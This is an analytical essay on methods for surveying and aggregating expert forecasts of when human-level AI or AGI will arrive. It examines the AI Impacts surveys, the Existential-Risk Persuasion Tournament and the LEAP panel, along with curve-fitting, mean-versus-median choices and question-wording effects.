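The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in 2023 is harder to attribute to question format, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Chance cannot explain the gap, which has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys with published dates for both. Differences between respondents cannot explain it either, because the questions were randomly assigned. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. The two versions of their paper together suggest several possible explanations, and some of the survey's other results can be used to test them.

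Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two forecasts. The HLMI curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be near 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve has reached only 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, participants would have to believe that disasters will prevent about two thirds of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise arrive within fourteen years, and few people are that pessimistic.

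**Physical work.** The survey asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. If participants pictured occupations as including manual work and tasks as done on a computer, they should have expected manual jobs to be automated last. Their answers suggest that they did not see robotics as the main obstacle, although healthcare includes surgery, which is manual, and they had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have brought computing to mind.

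Some participants may have estimated when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake, which is easy to make because "automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy. But participants got the same instruction for both milestones, and the survey didn't check whether they followed it, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from this.

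**Different ideas of a task.** Someone might think of a task as a short, well-defined piece of work, and of an occupation as also including judgement about what to do next and responsibility for the result. Strictly, "every task" covers those things too, but the forecasts for single tasks suggest that participants did not read it so strictly. The latest dates on the list of 39 were 22 years for routinely proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish and 27 years for solving a famous open problem. The forecast for HLMI was 24 years, so participants expected machines to do "every task" at about the time they would do the hardest tasks on the list. Forecasting HLMI three years before the solution of an open problem is not strictly a contradiction, since HLMI requires only that machines outdo human workers, who had not solved those problems either. But it fits the idea that participants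 were thinking of tasks like the ones on the list.

Before giving a date for FAOL, participants had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and of an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore already had a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reached FAOL. The HLMI group had no such exercise, and the phrase "every task" may have left them thinking about AI progress in general.

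A third set of answers gives some support for this. The survey asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives human-level performance in the median area after 19 years. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date should depend on the slowest area rather than the median one, and the agreement does not confirm the earlier date. If the HLMI forecast matches what respondents expect of a typical area, they may have been answering an easier question than the one the survey asked.

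The last two explanations fit the data best, and both suggest that the HLMI date is probably too early for what its definition literally demands. They do not show that 2116 is right. The FAOL date moved by 48 years between one survey and the next, and it lies far beyond the latest year that the fixed-years questions covered, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. A simple test would be to give half the FAOL group the final question without the run of occupations before it and see how much of the gap disappears.

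A loose reading of HLMI may be less of a problem than it seems for forecasting APS systems, because Carlsmith's milestone doesn't depend on whether the last occupation takes until 2116 to automate. If participants who were asked about HLMI were imagining machines that are better than people at most intellectual work, their answers may apply to APS systems better than the official definition suggests. However, this interpretation relies on a guess about what they imagined.

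### Who answers, and how carefully

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not take it. That is normal for a mass email to specialists, but it means the results could be far from the views of the whole group. If half the respondents hold a certain view, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the others think. Whether the true share is likely to be far from 50% depends on why people chose to answer.

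Researchers who already find the future of AI exciting or alarming might be more willing to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and by paying respondents. In a pilot, a group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate than a group offered none, so they extended the offer to everyone. But the emails contained the organisers' names and links to previous surveys, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* the first survey had been the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so many recipients must have known what kind of questions to expect.

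The team then looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences would distort the result only if the missing people expected different dates, and the data mostly show no sign of that. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI, but region did. Participants who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a region. If we treat them as the same group that was slow to respond, adding the missing members would raise their share to about 46% and bring the overall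 date forward by less than a year, a tiny shift compared with the effects of question wording.

Public records don't show what the non-respondents believe, however, and two people with the same job and citation count can have opposite views about AI. The best evidence on this point is how much the participants had already thought about the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The surveyors take this as a sign that they did not attract many enthusiasts, and they are right that such a small group could not have moved the aggregate very far.

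The same figure is also a reason to trust the answers less. More than nine in ten participants were AI experts who had not thought a great deal about the question, and they answered it in a 16-minute survey. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people (about 7%) because their probabilities fell over time, although a milestone cannot be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. This check catches only obvious mistakes. People who answer quickly and without a settled view are probably also the most sensitive to wording, so the large framing effects are not surprising.

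On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about when AI researchers would become automatable.

Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It did not choose the participants, who qualified by publishing, and the surveyors registered their 2023 analysis in advance and released the anonymized data. But most of the well-known evidence on the feasibility premise has depended on the same funder, which is a reason for some caution when several sources seem to agree.

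### Surveys that give no date

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked a panel of 24 experienced researchers to report on the state of the field. Their report, AAAI (2025), includes a much-quoted survey with 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This finding leaves open whether new approaches could produce it, so it need not contradict the AI Impacts result, though commentators sometimes contrast the two as if one group of researchers expected human-level AI by 2047 and the other did not expect it at all.

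The two results are compatible because the AAAI question is about a method and has no deadline. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2070 and, if it fails, gives new ideas a 60% chance of succeeding by then. Their total for 2070 is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.60), or 68%. A colleague who gives scaling the same chance but new ideas only 10% would arrive at 28%. Both would be among the 76%, yet the first is more confident about AGI than Carlsmith was about APS systems. An optimist about scaling could also think it won't produce AGI until 2090.

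The answers also depend on what each respondent counted as a current approach. The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, just as laboratories were starting to train models to reason at length before answering. Someone who pictured larger models trained on more text might have said that scaling would fail while expecting a great deal from the newer training. The survey does show that most of its respondents thought something more than scale was needed. This bears on the premise because forecasts that simply extend trends in computing power rely on the methods continuing to work. Turning the finding into a probability for 2070 requires a further judgement about how soon the missing ideas will be found.

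A more recent survey has the same limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People with opposite beliefs about timing can hold this policy view. One researcher may want a halt because she thinks dangerous systems are two years away, and another because he thinks they are twenty years away and there is still time to prepare.

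## How individual answers become one probability curve

The AI Impacts survey's date of 2047 for HLMI is the year in which the average of 1,714 individual probability curves reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate", which a reader could easily take to mean that half the researchers gave an earlier date and half a later one. The median of the researchers' dates is a different quantity, and combining the same answers differently can move the result by decades.

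### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each participant supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. In 2023 the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for any other year, the analysts need a continuous curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used the gamma distribution for the 2016 survey, and the later surveys kept it. Its cumulative curve is

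F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years of the survey. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. For each person, a computer finds the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the years that go with them:

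(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can usually match two of the answers exactly but not all three. The mismatch is often small. For example, if someone gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve can pass within about two percentage points of each.

The fit matters more for years far beyond those the answers cover. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will never arrive. The curve's shape also determines the probabilities for later years that the person did not discuss. For example, the median answers about FAOL in the fixed-years format were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The best-fitting gamma curve for someone who gave those three answers reaches 50% after about 150 years and 90% after more than 300.

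### From many curves to one

The AI Impacts team then takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2040 at 80%, 10% and 5%. The mean is about 32%, although two of the three answered 10% or less and the median is 10%. The table continues the example with invented answers for later years.

| By year | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
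|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 2050 | 95% | 30% | 15% | 47% | 30% |
| 2060 | 99% | 50% | 31% | 60% | 50% |
| 2070 | 99% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 70% |

Ana's curve crosses 50% before 2040, Ben's in 2060 and Chloe's in 2070, so the median of their 50% dates is 2060. The mean curve crosses 50% about eight years earlier, in about 2052, because Ana is almost certain by then, which raises the average to 50% while Ben and Chloe are still below it.

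The 2023 survey shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Among people asked how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years, while the averaged curve for that group crossed 50% after 17. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 20, so the exact size of the gap means little.

### Means, medians and odds

The mean is the right choice if we think one of the forecasters has the correct probability but have no idea which one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%. The mean also reflects minority views. Ana may have noticed something that Ben and Chloe missed, but the median for 2040 would still be 10% if she had said 11% instead of 80%.

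However, the mean barely changes when one expert's probability drops from small to tiny. Another method is to convert each probability into odds (10% is 1 to 9), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert back. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this method, also called logarithmic pooling, as averaging the experts' evidence. Moving someone from 10% to 1% takes as much evidence as moving them from 50% to about 8%, and the method gives the two changes equal weight. The table shows how the forecast for 2040 changes if Chloe becomes more sceptical.

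| Chloe's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The last row shows why pooling odds is impractical for these surveys. One person who answers 0% overrules everyone else, and many of the researchers answered 0% or 100%. The method can work in a small group that avoids the extremes. Atkinson, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted gamma curves to a few forecasts of AGI, pooled the odds, and got a 50% date of 2043. The results were much like those of the method used before. But extreme answers should have so much influence only if the people who gave them had good reasons, and a researcher who types 0% in a 16-minute survey may just mean "very unlikely".

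The median avoids this problem. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, also show that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. It is doubtful that AI researchers meet either condition. They follow the same news and read many of the same papers, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are about events decades away.

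The choice between mean and median also affects the direct forecasts of the feasibility premise. Among both Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters working alone, a few low answers pull the mean seven to nine percentage points below the median.

### People who answer "never"

An average of dates, unlike an average of probabilities, has no obvious way to include the answer "never". The survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) included a box for this answer. Seven of the 170 respondents ticked it when asked for the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach 50%, and 28 did when asked about 90%. The paper's averages leave these answers out, so they describe only the people who named a year. Even among those people, the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081 and the median 2040, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before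 2012.

In 2023 the AI Impacts team kept "never" answers and recorded them as 100 million years, which makes a mean date useless. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years but the mean was 784,000 years, even though fewer than 1% of the answers can have been "never". The team averaged the probabilities for each year, which is much less sensitive to such answers because someone who expects FAOL never to happen adds a zero for each year.

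Fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's answers can remove a "never" before the averaging starts. Suppose a researcher expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 30 years and a 50% chance within 100, and says the probability will never reach 90%. A gamma curve can match the first two answers exactly. By the year 100 million it is at 100% instead of 90%, but this adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares, so the curve still counts as a good fit. It passes 99% after a little over 400 years and so no longer reflects the researcher's lasting doubt. This has almost no effect on a forecast for 2070, but it makes the far end of the published curves look more certain than the answers they are based on.

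The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey implies that fewer than one in 200 respondents said "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about one in six did, even though its version of HLMI was easier to achieve. The surveys had different respondents, but Müller and Bostrom's "never" box probably made a difference too, because AI Impacts' participants had to think of typing "never" into a field that asked for a number of years.

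### Which choices move the result

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and tested each step separately. He found that the gamma curve fits some people's answers very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. This happens partly because the fit uses squared error, which treats that mistake as no worse than confusing 50% with 60%. He tried a rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither change affected the combined forecast much. The flexible curves come from his own proprietary software, but he published the fitted results so that others can check them.

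The method of combining the curves matters more. For every milestone he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern in a survey of AI researchers and the public about when AI systems will have subjective experience. The mean probability for 2025 was 12% and the median 1.4%. For 2050 they were 52% and 50%, and for 2070 they were 62% and 70%. The choice between mean and median can therefore greatly change a claim about the next few years but barely change the 50% date.

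Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also combines HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, giving them equal weight. The table compares his result with that of the original method.

| Milestone and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
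| HLMI and FAOL together: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Nearly all of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applies his method to the two milestones separately, the 50% dates are very similar to the original ones. Using the median instead of the mean mostly changes the ends of the curve. The mean for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority of the fitted curves stay low for centuries, which holds down the mean much more than the median.

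### Combining different questions

The published HLMI date combines the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats because the team does not know which is more accurate. This is reasonable, but it makes the date depend on how many participants get each format. If three quarters of them had received the fixed-years questions, the date would have been later even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

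Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are also two versions of one question, and that anyone who won't combine them shouldn't combine the formats either. The comparison is imperfect because the two formats concern exactly the same event, while participants may have understood "every task" and "all occupations" as different events, in which case 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

He has a better argument from how people use the survey. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing it, six reported only the HLMI date, one reported both the HLMI date and the later FAOL date, and none reported only the FAOL date. A single combined figure would prevent authors from choosing the date that suits them. Reporting both dates together would also prevent this, without merging two milestones that may be different.

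The choice of curve determines whether the survey's estimate for the feasibility premise is above or below 50%. In 2070, the mean curve for HLMI is between 50% and 80%, while Adamczewski's combined curve is just under 50%. Both numbers are only lower limits if APS systems are easier to build than HLMI.

### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

A combined probability of 50% can come from a hundred people who all think the chances are even, or from fifty who are sure the milestone will be reached and fifty who are sure it won't. In the second case, half the people are badly wrong, and finding out why they disagree could move a reader's own estimate close to 0% or 100%.

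Averaging forecasters' probabilities combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between them. The variance of the combined curve, a measure of its spread, equals the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their mean dates. Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone around 2040 and another around 2080, each with a standard deviation of five years. The individual variance is 25 and the variance between the two dates is 400, so the combined curve has a variance of 425, almost all of it from disagreement, and a standard deviation of about 21 years. Averaging the dates they give for each probability instead removes the disagreement. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* explains that the resulting curve has the same mean but is always narrower. Here it would be centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of five years, even though both forecasters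 consider 2060 almost impossible.

The 2016 survey's combined forecast was also far from the forecasts of two groups within it. It gave HLMI an even chance within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 for those who took it in North America.

Adamczewski shows that respondents disagreed widely in 2023. His combined curve gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of the individual curves are below 1% in that year and another quarter are above 60%. By 2103 the combined chance is 80%, and the middle half of the individual curves ranges from 25% to 100%. For FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so few respondents hold views close to an average near the middle. Some of this spread comes from question wording, because people who agreed would still have answered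 differently if they saw different wordings.

The published graphs make the disagreement easy to miss. Grace and colleagues draw a narrow band around each combined curve and label it a 95% confidence interval. They calculate it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents and measuring how much the average changes. The band therefore shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual HLMI or FAOL curves would cover almost the entire graph.

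## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Respondents to an AI Impacts survey answer once, in about 15 minutes, and receive $50 regardless of what they write. No colleague challenges their answers. Each new survey also goes to a new list of authors, so when the forecast date changes, it is hard to tell whether anyone has changed their mind.

Forecasting tournaments and standing panels are meant to fix these problems. Their organisers recruit superforecasters as well as experts, ask for written reasons, and pay extra for accuracy. Some let participants argue with each other, and others ask the same people the same question again months later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025.

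### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecast dates for AI are now mostly of historical interest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, superforecasters and experts on various existential risks estimated the chance of global catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They also answered dozens of shorter-term questions, some about computing power and spending on AI.

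The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read what another team had written and made its final changes.

For one question, participants forecast when a single AI system would first meet a list of demanding criteria. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The experts also gave higher probabilities of disaster. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

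The organisers had hoped that argument would narrow such gaps, and they paid people for persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active. But several participants who commented on the announcement doubted that much real argument had taken place. One described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes were often hasty. Replies usually took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the details of the question. Another had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about whether experts and superforecasters would agree after a proper debate.

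Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19% according to one commenter. Another commenter, quoting the full report, writes that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the 14-year gap between the two groups' dates may be due as much to who signed up as to what they knew.

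Events in the next few years may not settle the argument either. The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed strongly about extinction, but they agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, and outcomes that both groups expect can't show which group is right about the rest of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of 172 questions, and all 38 were short-term.

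### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Organisers cannot reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, because the outcome is not yet known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had already tested a method of this kind, in which each person guesses what other forecasters will say about a question and the closest guesses earn the reward. The organisers can pay as soon as the other forecasters have answered.

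Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers assumes that careful people look at much the same evidence. If they do, the best way to predict their answers is to work out what the evidence supports. In one study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different rewards. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

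That result comes from questions whose answers the researchers could check. It is less clear that the method works for events decades away, where a whole group can share the same mistake. The method also gives people with unusual knowledge a reason to hide it. A researcher who has seen unpublished results might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 70% but expect everyone else to say 30%, in which case answering 30% earns the reward. The tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's.

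Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction. This gave participants less reason to distort their forecasts of extinction, which nobody could ever collect on.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That is some evidence for the lower figures, if the skill carries over to predicting distant events. The pattern may also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, which helps those with typical views predict others well. If low estimates were typical in the tournament, the people who gave them had this advantage whether or not their estimates were right.

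### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100, using two answer formats. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, which is 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million from people who answered in the form "1 in X".

The two versions differed in more than format, because the "1 in X" version included examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, that may have encouraged people to think of very large numbers. A percentage scale discourages very small estimates because 1% looks like the bottom of the scale. Someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other without noticing how different the two answers are.

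An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could still be large. If the public's answers shift by a factor of nearly a million, experts' answers could shift by much less and still change by a factor of a thousand.

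For most questions about timing, the danger is limited. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 would say "3 in 5" on the other form, and neither format pushes that answer towards zero. The effect could matter for forecasts of the next year or two, where people who write 1% or 5% for AGI may mean little more than "very unlikely". Their answers could also distort an average, because ten people who write 5% when they mean one in a million raise the group's mean as much as one person who really believes the chance is 50%.

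### Who sits on LEAP

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set out to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies, researchers at policy institutes, and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Invitees' recommendations added another 172 names.

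In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The expert group is much smaller than those in the AI Impacts surveys, but it covers a broader range of fields. An economist who knows little about training neural networks may still have a good idea of how fast a technology becomes cheap enough to use.

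Only a small minority of the about 4,000 people on the team's lists joined. People with ties to effective altruism, on a deliberately broad definition, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of initial invitees. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of initial invitees. The team corrected for these differences by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to people from overrepresented ones, but this barely changed the results.

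That is reassuring about effective altruism and laboratory staff in particular, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how exciting people find AI.

LEAP's experts do more work than survey respondents usually do. They earn $2,000 a year for answering roughly monthly surveys of five or six questions each. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants see background information and past data before answering, and they explain their answers, with experts averaging 92 words per question. People and language models judge the explanations, and the best win prizes.

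The team also awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If you think an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you exaggerate and say 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

These efforts have not produced agreement. On many questions, LEAP's panellists give a range as well as a central estimate, so Murphy and colleagues can separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Each accounts for about half of the total variation. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, so the disagreement is mostly within professions.

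### When a panel decides the answer

Some of LEAP's questions have an outside measure, such as a score on a mathematics test, but others have no such measure. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI progress will be "rapid" may still disagree in 2030 about whether it was. For these cases the institute uses panel-resolved questions, in which forecasters predict what the panel itself will say at that later date and are scored against the panel's answer.

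The first survey presented three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

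When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that this treated a predicted share of votes as a probability, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed why the mistake matters. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

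An expert might think rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, rather than the 25% chance she gives rapid progress. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

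It is also hard to infer the experts' beliefs from their answers. Suppose they all answered the question as the institute worded it. If they expected 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 10% otherwise, their average answer of 23% implies an average belief of about 16%. If they expected 70% and 5%, it implies about 28%. But some may not have answered the question as worded. The full text is three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread it. Some experts probably just gave their probability of a rapid world, but we can't tell which.

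The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but it defended the design. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that some people may be stubborn enough to call progress rapid whatever happens, and that it is useful to have them predict what the other experts will say. He also argued that several kinds of evidence supported the report's main findings, which did not depend on this question. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the report as a whole, and suggested asking people directly what they believe and then adding questions that the institute can score. This would take a few minutes longer, but it would record people's beliefs and still let the institute reward accuracy.

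The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario is far too optimistic for a lower limit. That scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. A panellist who expects less can still choose "slow" as the best match, but placing so much progress at the slow end may lead people to treat it as the minimum. Readers disagree even about the present, since others thought the slow scenario had already come true.

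### The panel's forecast for AGI

LEAP asked about the date of AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 2025 professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

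The article also gives a different definition in a footnote: the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter in one way, because beating the top performer is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. It is looser in two others, because it sets no limit on cost and requires only "the vast majority" of all tasks rather than 90% of the tasks in each occupation. The article's results are based on the longer definition, so that is the one to quote with them.

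This question is also resolved by the panel. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert put this at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, assumes that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts put a 20% chance on the panel not agreeing by then. Multiplying by 0.8 to include that possibility lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, so the experts do not think AGI is more likely than not by that year.

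| By | Probability, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, seven years after the date most people will remember from the article.

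These overall figures are rough, because the 80% and the three dates are separate medians for the whole group. People who doubt that AGI will arrive this century probably also give later dates, and multiplying medians ignores this. It would be better to multiply each expert's own answers and then combine the results.

Asking in two steps has an advantage over fixed-probabilities questions, which make it hard for respondents to express doubt that a milestone will ever arrive. LEAP's panellists can express that doubt in the first number, then give dates that assume the milestone does arrive.

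The need for a vote affects the answer less than it did in the scenario question, because here the panellists gave a real probability. For example, someone might be 85% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and think the panel would agree 90% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't. That person should answer 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 77%. The dates are also likely to be somewhat late because a laboratory might build such a system years before a company sells it, and half the panel might take longer still to accept that it meets the definition.

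There may also be no panel left to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey, and most of the probability in the table falls long after that. A panellist in 2026 has to imagine the opinion of a group that may have entirely different members by 2050, or none. The accuracy prizes can do little to encourage careful forecasts so far ahead.

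The forecast does not apply directly to APS systems, because a machine that outperforms nine in ten professional scientists, but not the best ones, could count as AGI under LEAP's definition and still lack what Carlsmith calls advanced capability. Most people would probably expect APS systems to arrive before AGI, as Good Judgment's superforecasters did, but the definition allows the reverse order.

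### Superforecasters catching up

In 2026, superforecasters gave the same 80% as the experts, with a median date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, again assuming that the panel agrees before 2100. In the tournament four years earlier, their date had been 14 years later than the experts'. The two studies used different people and definitions, so these figures can't measure how much anyone changed their forecast. They do suggest that the old contrast between worried experts and relaxed superforecasters no longer applies to timing.

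LEAP provides better evidence of a shift because the same people answered one question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth survey, panellists used the statistician Nate Silver's scale to predict how important AI would be by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

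The superforecasters therefore moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. Because the same people answered twice, we can see that the new average came from modest changes in both directions, which a one-off survey would not have shown.

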